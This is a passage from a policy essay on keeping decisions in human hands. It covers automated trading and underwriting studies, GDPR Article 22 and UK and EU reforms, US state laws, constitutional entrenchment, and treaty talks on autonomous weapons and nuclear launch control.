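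*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured the races directly, using London data that included orders that arrived too late. Each stock in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. The races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The paper estimates that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that the profits at stake are about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

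This shows that firms kept buying speed long after it had stopped helping their customers much. It doesn't show that investors would be better off with specialists, since spreads might still be narrower than they were on the floor. A person takes around a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long as a typical race, so no human market maker could have competed.

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to match orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second. Orders in the same batch would trade at one price, so arriving a few microseconds earlier would rarely matter, and firms would have to compete on price instead of speed. But a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to think, so batching would help investors without bringing back human traders.

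### Mortgages and life insurance

An underwriter decides whether to lend to someone or insure them, for how much, and on what terms. Mortgage underwriters used to read a file on the applicant's income, debts, credit history and house, and judge whether the applicant would repay.

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from lenders, did much to change this. According to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Freddie Mac asked lenders in July 1995 to add credit scores to their usual reviews and to look most closely at applicants with poor scores. That year it also introduced Loan Prospector, which scored the loan as well as the borrower. National Mortgage News' *Freddie LP Hits 25MM Mark* reports that the system evaluated about 38,000 loans in 1995 and 8.2 million in 2002. By 2023, about two thirds of new US mortgages went through Freddie Mac's system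 or Fannie Mae's, according to the economists Johnson and Tzur-Ilan.

No statute required any of this. But a lender that wanted to sell its loans had to satisfy one of two dominant buyers, so it had less choice than a firm in an ordinary market.

The software also changed lending standards. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, explain that a borrower's debt-to-income ratio added little to the models' predictions of default. The new systems therefore let people borrow more relative to their income. That may have been reasonable for each loan, but it meant that a few people at two companies made a large decision, for most of the country, about how much debt households should carry.

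Life insurers automated later. Their underwriters traditionally read an applicant's medical history and blood and urine test results. From the 2010s, many US insurers let software approve healthier applicants without the tests, using prescription, driving and other records, and sent the remaining cases to a person.

### Machine and human underwriters compared

Car loans provide the best direct comparison. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

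The human underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's made 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's borrowers were also 1.6 points less likely to default, but they paid interest rates 0.44 points higher, so some of the lender's gain came from charging customers more.

The humans' poor record seems to come partly from their incentives. The lender had stricter rules for risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved many risky loans just below that threshold and charged less for them, apparently to win business from rival lenders. The machine's loans in this range were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years. If the lender had rewarded its underwriters when borrowers repaid, it might have closed some of the gap without a machine.

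In the 2025 version of this experiment, Jansen and colleagues report that humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that the humans did worse on risky and complex ones, even though people often expect humans to do best on complicated cases. An earlier case study, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, also favours automation. A large car finance company's profits rose by roughly $1,000 a loan after it adopted automated scoring, partly because it refused more of the riskiest applicants and partly because it could offer larger loans to safer borrowers.

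All this happened in fairly normal times, but Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied lending when COVID-19 made past data a poor guide. She examined about 180,000 loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, where automatic approval rose sharply above certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are very similar, so a difference in defaults probably reflects whether a person or the automated system made the decision.

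Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in default rates between automated and human-approved loans. Afterwards, automated loans were more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three. The human underwriters had become more cautious, approving smaller loans for shorter periods, while the software's decisions had apparently changed little.

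These numbers are probably less exact than they look. Only 2.7% of loans in this sample defaulted within three years, and crossing a cutoff raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 percentage points, so Khoei had to scale up a small difference to get her estimates. But she also found that fully automated lenders did worse after the pandemic began than lenders that used both methods, which supports the general conclusion.

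### The work that people kept

Many car lenders use software to approve the clearly good applications and reject the clearly bad ones. A credit analyst reviews the rest, along with any that contain contradictions, such as an address that doesn't match the applicant's social security number. The analyst doesn't see everything behind the software's recommendation and judges the file independently, which should reduce automation bias.

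Lenders differ in how much they leave to human underwriters. In Khoei's data, Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, Nissan's finance arm underwrote more than half its loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank used only people. When the pandemic began, lenders that used both methods sent somewhat more loans to humans, but their underwriters were already busy and new ones were hard to hire. A lender that keeps a few underwriters for emergencies may have too few when it needs them.

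In 2025 and 2026 people also still handled large commercial insurance, where each factory or ship is different and there are few past cases to fit a formula to. At Lloyd's of London, one underwriter typically negotiates the price and terms for such a risk, and others then take a share. Ki, which began underwriting there in 2021, uses an algorithm to decide which shares to take, but it mostly follows terms that a person has negotiated. People at banks and insurers also set the rules that the software applies, including the cutoffs for which cases a human sees.

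The NYSE still has a trading floor, where the specialists' successors help run the opening and closing auctions. When the exchange shut the floor for two months in 2020 because of COVID-19, trading continued electronically.

### How fast competition replaces people

A simple model shows how an advantage in growth turns into control of a market. Let R be the market share of machine-run firms divided by the share of firms that rely on people. If machine-run firms grow faster by a fraction s each year, R is multiplied by 1 + s each year, so after t years

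R(t) = R(0) × (1 + s)^t

With a 1% share, machine-run firms start at R = 1/99, and they have half the market when R = 1. The time this takes is

t = ln(99) / ln(1 + s)

| Growth advantage (s) | Years from 1% to 50% of the market | Further years to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 232 | 111 |
| 10% | 48 | 23 |
| 50% | 11 | 5 |

At s = 50%, machine-run firms have only about 7% of the market after five years, so someone who looked then might wrongly conclude that people were safe from displacement.

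In the stock market, the ratio of other markets' share to the NYSE's rose from 0.26 to 2.98 between January 2005 and October 2009. The same formula puts s at roughly 67% a year.

A profit advantage doesn't turn directly into a growth advantage, though. If two car lenders put all their profits into new loans, one making 29.1% and the other 26.4%, the first would grow only about 2% faster with each round of lending. It would need more than 200 rounds to go from 1% to half the market. This leaves out what it saves on salaries, but growth alone is too slow to explain what happened. Most firms bought the machine themselves, as the car lender in the experiment did, rather than waiting for a machine-run rival to outgrow them. A rule that protected human decisions would have had to stop them from buying it.

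The model also assumes that s is constant, but evidence from car lending suggests it isn't. Khoei found that the automated share of loans barely moved between 2018 and 2022. If that share had started at 60% and machine-run lenders had grown 10% faster each year than human-run ones, it would have reached 69% by 2022. Some lenders may keep people to protect against bad years, but this is worthwhile only if the bad years are very bad. If machine-run firms gain 10% a year for nine years, R rises to 2.36 times its starting value, and a crisis in the tenth year would have to cut R by 58% to cancel the gain.

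### What a rule would have needed

Suppose Congress had required a person to approve every trade and mortgage starting in 1995. To work, the rule would have had to bind nearly all competitors from the start. If it had missed firms with 20% of the market, and those firms had grown 50% faster by using machines, they would have had half the market in less than three and a half years.

Borders would also have been a serious problem for a law reserving trading for humans. In early 1997, most trading in futures on German government bonds took place in a pit in London. By the end of 1998, nearly all of it had moved to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt. A British law protecting the pit would probably have made no difference, because traders could do business elsewhere. Human underwriting of mortgages is easier to protect, because the house stays where it is. A legislature could make mortgages unenforceable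 unless a human had underwritten them, wherever the lender was based.

Regulators would then need to detect people who signed without reviewing. This is easy for fast trading, because nobody can approve an order in ten millionths of a second. Detection is as hard for mortgages as it is for insurance denials. If skipping the review saved $40 a loan, a lender with 100,000 loans a year would save $4 million. With a 10% chance of being caught each year, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make cheating unprofitable.

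Finally, a rule reserving this work for humans would have needed supporters willing to accept its drawbacks. Investors would have faced wider spreads and borrowers longer waits, and few of them cared whether a human handled their order or loan application.

Trading halts meet some of these conditions. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and this happened four times in March 2020. No exchange gains customers by obeying less strictly, and everyone can see whether trading has stopped. But a halt only gives people time to decide without requiring them to, and their algorithms can start trading again when it ends. Some halts are too short even for that. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic pause in a Chicago futures market lasted five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

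Financial rules that require human sign-off often apply to the system rather than to individual decisions. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker's chief executive must certify annually that the firm's controls on market access meet the requirements. One signature can therefore cover millions of trades, which makes someone answerable even though no person judges each trade.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for many buyers with small deposits, comes closer to reserving a decision for humans. Its scorecard gives only two results, "Accept" and "Refer", and a human underwriter must review every application marked "Refer" before the loan can go ahead. The software can approve an applicant's credit but can't reject it, much as California lets an insurer's software approve care but not deny it. The FHA can withhold insurance from any lender that ignores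 this rule, but it can't make lenders take on applicants who need a manual review. A lender that finds these reviews too expensive can turn those applicants away, which makes the software's result final for them.

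## Statutes and constitutions that require a human decider

A legislature can put a rule that reserves a decision for humans in an ordinary statute, which a later majority can repeal, or entrench it in a constitution. Most existing rules are statutes. One of the oldest is a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions about a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred officials and companies from relying on such a profile alone. France relaxed the rule for officials in 2018, but the rule for courts still stands. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995 and replaced it with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

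### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan would normally count. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and they are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

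A lot depends on the word "necessary" in Article 22. The 2018 guidance from data-protection authorities suggests that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift them. An employer with 50 presumably wouldn't. Under the usual legal test, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well. But a lender whose software predicts defaults better than any of its staff can argue that no human method works equally well. Article 22 could therefore permit more automated decisions as software improves, even if nobody amends it.

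In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, as part of its Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. The Commission also wanted to establish that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that companies could then justify automation simply because their business model depends on it.

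The member states' first draft, negotiated in the Council of the EU, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The May draft restored some of them. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, explains that it kept the "right not to be subject" wording but moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that influences courts without binding them. Barczentewicz, whose organisation had lobbied for looser rules, regrets the move. The Council announced its agreed position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still has to settle a final text with the European Parliament.

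This episode is only weak evidence that rules reserving decisions for humans are relaxed once machines decide better. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), justifies the package on grounds of competitiveness, lower compliance costs and legal certainty, and doesn't argue that software makes the decisions more accurately.

### The British version

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it, with full effect from February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

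A British lender that uses only someone's income and payment history can now refuse a loan automatically without showing that automation is necessary or asking for consent. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The earlier ban on fully automated decisions still mostly applies when they use sensitive data, so a health insurer generally can't let software refuse claims by itself.

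A human now has to get involved in a loan decision only if the applicant asks. The health insurer Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal denials made with its PxDx system. If loan applicants asked at the same rate, people would look at 5,000 of every 100,000 refusals.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The EU court took a similar approach in the SCHUFA case. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but a minister can specify what counts in regulations. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review, says the review should be timely and competent.

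The intelligence services have a much easier test to meet. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Having an officer who could look at each case but never does would apparently be enough to pass.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

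These conditions support human judgment, but they don't generally reserve decisions for humans. It may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

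The EU AI Act's human oversight duty has been delayed. For uses such as hiring and lending, it was due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Member states backed a delay in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and it became law in July. In the meantime, organisations will build their procedures around the software, which may make effective oversight more expensive to introduce later.

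### New reservations in American states

American states have been adding rules that reserve certain decisions for humans, including California's law on insurance denials. In September 2026 California also banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone.

A ban on AI-only decisions can be easy to satisfy, because a manager who approves the software's choice might claim that the AI didn't decide alone. A 2025 California bill, which the governor vetoed, tried to deal with this. If an employer relied mainly on software to fire or discipline a worker, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file and evaluations by managers.

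Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work, but it may not make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The ban on conversations is harder to reduce to a formality than the rule on plans, because a client can usually tell whether a person is running the session. But someone who wants an AI therapist can easily get around the ban by describing their problems to a general chatbot that nobody sells as therapy.

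| Rule | What must the human do? | Is a quick signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Have real influence, unless an exception applies | No, but under an exception nobody needs to sign |
| UK, ordinary data | Intervene if the person asks | Nobody needs to sign at first |
| UK, sensitive data | Be meaningfully involved, unless an exception applies | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to oversee, override and stop the system | The Act usually requires no signature |
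| California, insurance denials | Make the determination and consider the patient's case | No, but it is hard to detect |
| California, firing | Take part in the decision | Employers may argue that it is |
| Illinois, therapy | Conduct the therapy, and review any treatment plan | Not for conversations, but perhaps in practice for plans |

All of these rules are ordinary law and can be changed quickly. The GDPR's version of Article 22 applied in the UK for less than eight years before it was changed.

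### Whether to bind later majorities

Supporters of a reservation rule could try to protect it by putting it in a constitution. The political theorist Jon Elster makes the classic argument for this kind of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses knew the Sirens' song would tempt him to steer onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. A society that expects to be tempted can likewise limit its own future choices. If voters expect cheap and accurate software to tempt them into giving up one human decision after another, they could constitutionally reserve those decisions for humans before the software arrives.

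In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that a later majority may have changed its mind for good reasons. He imagines a believer who locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, so that reading them can't make her doubt her faith. If she later asks for the key, she may have thought of something new, unlike a drunk asking for his car keys. Elster himself came to doubt the comparison with Ulysses, pointing out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that the people who write a constitution mostly bind others.

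Waldron's objection is strongest against a rule that is justified by accuracy, because later voters will know more about how accurate the machine is. In the earlier example, an insurer's physicians make 3,000 more errors a year than its software would. If entrenchment delayed repeal by ten years, it would cause 30,000 extra errors at that one insurer.

Elster's argument is better suited to rules meant to keep a government dependent on people. Later voters may understand AI better but have less power to act on that understanding, because a government that no longer needs soldiers or parole boards can more easily ignore voters. The argument is also better suited to rules that reserve decisions people would lose the skill to make if they handed them to AI.

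A constitution can also slow a change without blocking it. To amend its constitution, Greece requires votes in two successive parliaments, with an election in between. An amendment to let machines decide might fail if public enthusiasm for it was brief, but would probably pass if support lasted through the election.

### What constitutions say about machines

Greece is now using this procedure for a clause on AI. Newsday quoted the proposed text in May 2026: "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". The text also says that risks should be reduced and benefits realised. An opinion piece in To Vima warns that putting AI in the constitution could become "a placeholder" instead of a legal commitment.

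The clause reserves no decision for a human. A government could replace every parole board with software and argue that this served the prosperity of society. The clause is also not yet part of the constitution. None of the proposed amendments received 180 of the 300 votes in September, so the next parliament will need 180 votes, rather than 151, to adopt any of them (LiFO, *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*, 2026).

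Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the data that devices collect from it. The amendment limits what companies and researchers may do to people, but it doesn't reserve decisions for humans either. A general clause can still have some effect. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator who had bought its headset. A court might similarly use Greece's AI clause to protect some human decisions, though the text gives little guidance on which.

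Older clauses about fair trials come closer to reserving decisions for humans. In Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that due process allows a judge to consider a computed risk score but not to treat it as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Huq reads this as requiring a human judge to remain involved in the decision. After a judge used ChatGPT in a case about a child's health care, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that AI may assist judges but not replace their reasoning.

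The clearest constitutional example of a decision reserved for humans is the right to a jury in the US Bill of Rights. Huq notes that if this right stops a judge from taking over the jury's job, it should also stop a machine. But the right has done much more to keep juries in existence than to keep them deciding cases. According to the Pew Research Center, about 90% of federal criminal defendants pleaded guilty in fiscal year 2018, and only 2% went to trial. Prosecutors offer lighter punishment in return for a plea, so most defendants give up the right. Juries still decide the cases they hear, but they came to hear few cases without any machine replacing them or any change to the constitutional text.

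### How long entrenched rules last

Entrenchment also depends on the constitution lasting. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that half are gone within 19 years. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, the share still in force after t years would be

0.5^(t/19)

If every constitution faced the same constant risk of being replaced, about a third would last 30 years and a sixth would last 50. The real risk varies a great deal between countries and over time, and a new constitution often copies clauses from the old one. Still, a clause in a typical constitution can't be relied on to last a century. Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are reasonably easy to amend. A country that makes its rules too hard to change may end up replacing the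 whole document.

American Prohibition shows that an entrenched ban can fail even in a durable constitution. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933, although repeal required the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

Prohibition had weakened long before its repeal. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), the economists Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. They inferred this from figures such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness, because there are no official statistics on illegal drinking. Doctors could legally prescribe whiskey, and some sold prescriptions to people who weren't ill, so a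 physician's signature often didn't reflect the medical judgment the law required.

Prohibition suggests that entrenching a rule in a constitution won't save it if most people come to dislike it. Patients could come to dislike a rule that reserves decisions for humans if they saw that software in a neighboring country made fewer mistakes. Prohibition is a single case, though, and a few large insurers are easier to police than millions of drinkers.

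### Writing rules that a signature can't satisfy

Entrenching a rule protects it from repeal but does little to stop companies from complying in name only, and could even encourage them to. If a rule is expensive to follow and nobody can repeal it, companies have more reason to look for ways to evade it. Better drafting could make evasion harder.

One option is to require a minimum average time per case. If the law required ten minutes per denial, a physician working 1,800 hours a year could sign at most 10,800 denials. An insurer that issued 100,000 denials in a year with five physicians would be breaking the law, since it would need at least ten. A regulator could find this out from the number of denials and the payroll, without opening any files. But physicians could leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, so a minimum rules out only the most blatant cases.

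Legislators could also require physicians to review each case before seeing the software's output, with timestamps to show that they recorded their decision and reasons first. This requirement conflicts with a convenient feature of California's law, which lets software approve care but not deny it. If an insurer sends physicians only the files its software didn't approve, they know the software's result before they start.

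The insurer could hide this by mixing in files the software would have approved. With 10,000 likely denials and 2,500 likely approvals, a physician would still know that each file had an 80% chance of being a likely denial. An equal mix would remove the hint, but it would add 10,000 files, or nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. The physician might also have another AI program write her reasons, which would be hard to detect.

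The law could also require audits that check whether physicians are using their own judgment, since they could meet a quota for overrides by choosing files at random. Suppose independent physicians decide 500 of the insurer's files without seeing anyone else's answer, and disagree with the software on 40. The insurer's own physicians are probably using their own judgment if they also rejected the software's answer on 30 of those 40, but probably not if they rejected it on only two. The independent physicians may be wrong about some files, but a difference that large would still be visible. The law could also forbid employers to set targets for agreement with the software, like the 1% target that naviHealth reportedly gave its staff.

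Numbers such as ten minutes don't belong in a constitution, because they would soon be out of date. A constitution could instead require that a person with enough time, information and authority make the decision, and leave the details to ordinary law. That carries a risk, as in Britain, where ministers can define meaningful human involvement by regulation. A minister could propose excluding reviews shorter than ten minutes, or counting a single click as meaningful involvement. Parliament could approve or reject the regulations but not normally amend them.

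## Treaties that would keep decisions on force in human hands

An army that requires a person to approve each attack could lose to one that doesn't. A government might therefore want every country to follow this rule, but not want to follow it alone.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval or let their weapons fire without it. In each cell of the table, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does.

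| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −15, 10 |
| A automates | 10, −15 | −5, −5 |

Whatever B does, A does 10 points better by automating, and B does 10 points better by automating whatever A does. So both automate and end up at −5, perhaps because accidents become more common and crises escalate faster. Both would do better under a treaty that both obeyed.

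This argument for a treaty assumes that two automated armies are worse for everyone than two armies that keep human approval. If automated weapons made far fewer mistakes, the last cell might be positive, and the argument would fail.

### When a state complies

Each state would still be tempted to cheat. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance that others detect it, and L what the cheater loses if they do. A state that cares only about these things complies if

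p × L > G

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 25% to deter cheating. If a cheater that got caught lost its gain too, 20% would be enough. The loss can also come from B's response instead of a formal punishment. If B automates as well, A gets −5 a year instead of 0, a loss of 40 over eight years.

The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. If more useful automation raises the gain to 30, the chance of detection has to exceed 75%. If the gain rises above 40, even certain detection is not enough.

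### Why human control is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether a person has to approve a weapon's shots. The same gun on a ship can fire with or without approval, depending on its mode, and a software change could switch many drones between the two. A government could show inspectors the version that requires approval and load the other after they leave.

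More inspections would help only if each had an independent chance of catching a cheater. If that chance were 5%, six visits would raise the total to about 26%, just enough in the example. But if the government changes the software before every visit, the sixth will find no more than the first. A state could also comply for years and then drop human approval on the first day of a war.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. The control system would record what the operator saw and the action the operator took to approve the attack. The state would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code computed from it. If someone later questioned the attack, the body could ask for the record and recompute the code, which would not match if anyone had altered the record.

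This would make it hard to invent an approval afterwards. But it would show only that someone pressed a button, not that they considered the decision, just as a signature on an insurance denial doesn't show that a physician read the file. Inspectors could look for operators who approved hundreds of attacks an hour, though a careful cheater would avoid that pattern.

Governments have shown little willingness to accept intrusive checks. When experts finished a draft text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting's last day.

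### What the experts agreed

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of governmental experts to agree on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their text by consensus on September 4, 2026.

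Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the text the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript. He said the text describes what counts as such a weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply, requires control and human judgment, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people responsible. He did not mention inspections, but the French delegate listed "verification measures" among the text's contents.

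The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it for. This makes verification slightly easier, because the text covers a gun with an automatic mode even if its crew never use that mode. But a remotely piloted drone could gain the same ability overnight through a software update. The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have picked out and a category within which the weapon chooses. The definition would apparently cover a drone told to attack any tank it found, but not one sent against a particular column of tanks.

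The wording on human control changed during the talks. A draft in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2026) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commenting on a later draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended putting "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Delegates described the final version as requiring "control and human judgment", in which "human" seems to apply only to judgment. A government might then argue that limits programmed into the weapon count as control, even if nobody can intervene during the attack.

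The text doesn't appear to require a person to approve each attack either. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the chair had asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. Italy's delegate said the agreed text allows both direct and indirect control. An officer might therefore satisfy the requirement by telling a drone in the morning where to search and what to attack, even if it didn't strike until that afternoon.

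Several governments regretted what the experts had left out of the text. France said it lacked limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, and Human Rights Watch had wanted an assurance that only a human could change them. Panama would have liked practical guidance on applying human judgment. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

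The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had asked for more in its paper for the experts' final session. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, partly on grounds of dignity, and restricting other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, which is much harder for a machine to judge.

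### What the military powers want

The positions below come from statements that governments made in September 2026.

| Country | On human control | On the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | It is important, but each state should choose its form | More talks, but no new bans or restrictions |
| United States | It helps states comply with existing law | A multi-year mandate, more meetings, and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
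| China | Said nothing specific | A mandate that everyone can accept, and continued development of rules |
| India | Said nothing specific | More deliberation, without stigmatising the technology |
| France | The text confirms that humans exercise it | Treaty negotiations, or another mandate if others won't agree |
| Turkey | The text sets no new legal standard | No step toward a binding treaty |

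Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm in war. This is the argument that whoever decides better should decide, applied to killing. If Russia is right, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths, but a government that expects to benefit from these weapons has a reason to make this claim whether or not it is true.

Russia's view that each state may decide for itself what human control means would also make a treaty hard to enforce, because states would have no common standard to hold their rivals to.

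On the other side, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Shortly before the November conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

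In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A year earlier, 156 states had supported a more cautious resolution, which asked for the experts' elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). No single state can block a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions don't oblige any state to disarm.

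The convention's protocols bind the states that accept them, but its members take decisions by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Even if each of the 128 members had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the proposal would pass only about 28% of the time.

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16, 2026, until early on November 21. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in support of a binding treaty.

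The members agreed to give the experts two more years. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both reactions are reasonable. The members have now agreed to develop an instrument, whereas the experts' earlier mandate covered only its elements. But the new mandate, like the earlier one, leaves the instrument's legal nature undecided, and the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them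 again in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could bypass these objections by negotiating elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. After talks under the convention produced only partial restrictions on landmines in 1996, a group of states negotiated a complete ban outside it the following year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa, which wants treaty negotiations, and India, which wants more deliberation, both warned in September against splitting the talks between forums.

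### Nuclear launch

Agreement came more easily for nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. The commitment, a sentence in a summary of their meeting, isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections.

The United States already had such a policy. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress supported this in the annual defence law of December 2024, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. A tougher bill from 2023 would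 have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

The statement in Lima has not led to a treaty. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes suggest that they would rather make such promises on their own terms, but don't show that either wants machines to launch missiles.

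Agreement is easier partly because automating a launch would gain these countries little. A country with missiles on submarines can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its bases, so it doesn't need a machine to launch within seconds. If the gain from cheating were 1 instead of 10, and the loss still 40, a 2.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. A mistaken launch could also destroy the country that made it. And the rule keeps the decision with the leaders who promised to follow it, whereas a rule about drones restricts what their generals can do.

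A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has more to gain from automating launch decisions. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if its leaders were dead. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the final step, but Perimeter shows that a government can be tempted to automate.

The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings that lead to it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He had no authority to launch, so a country could replace officers like him with software and still keep the promise made in Lima. A president with ten minutes to respond might then have little information besides the software's output.

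### Arms rules that held and arms rules that failed

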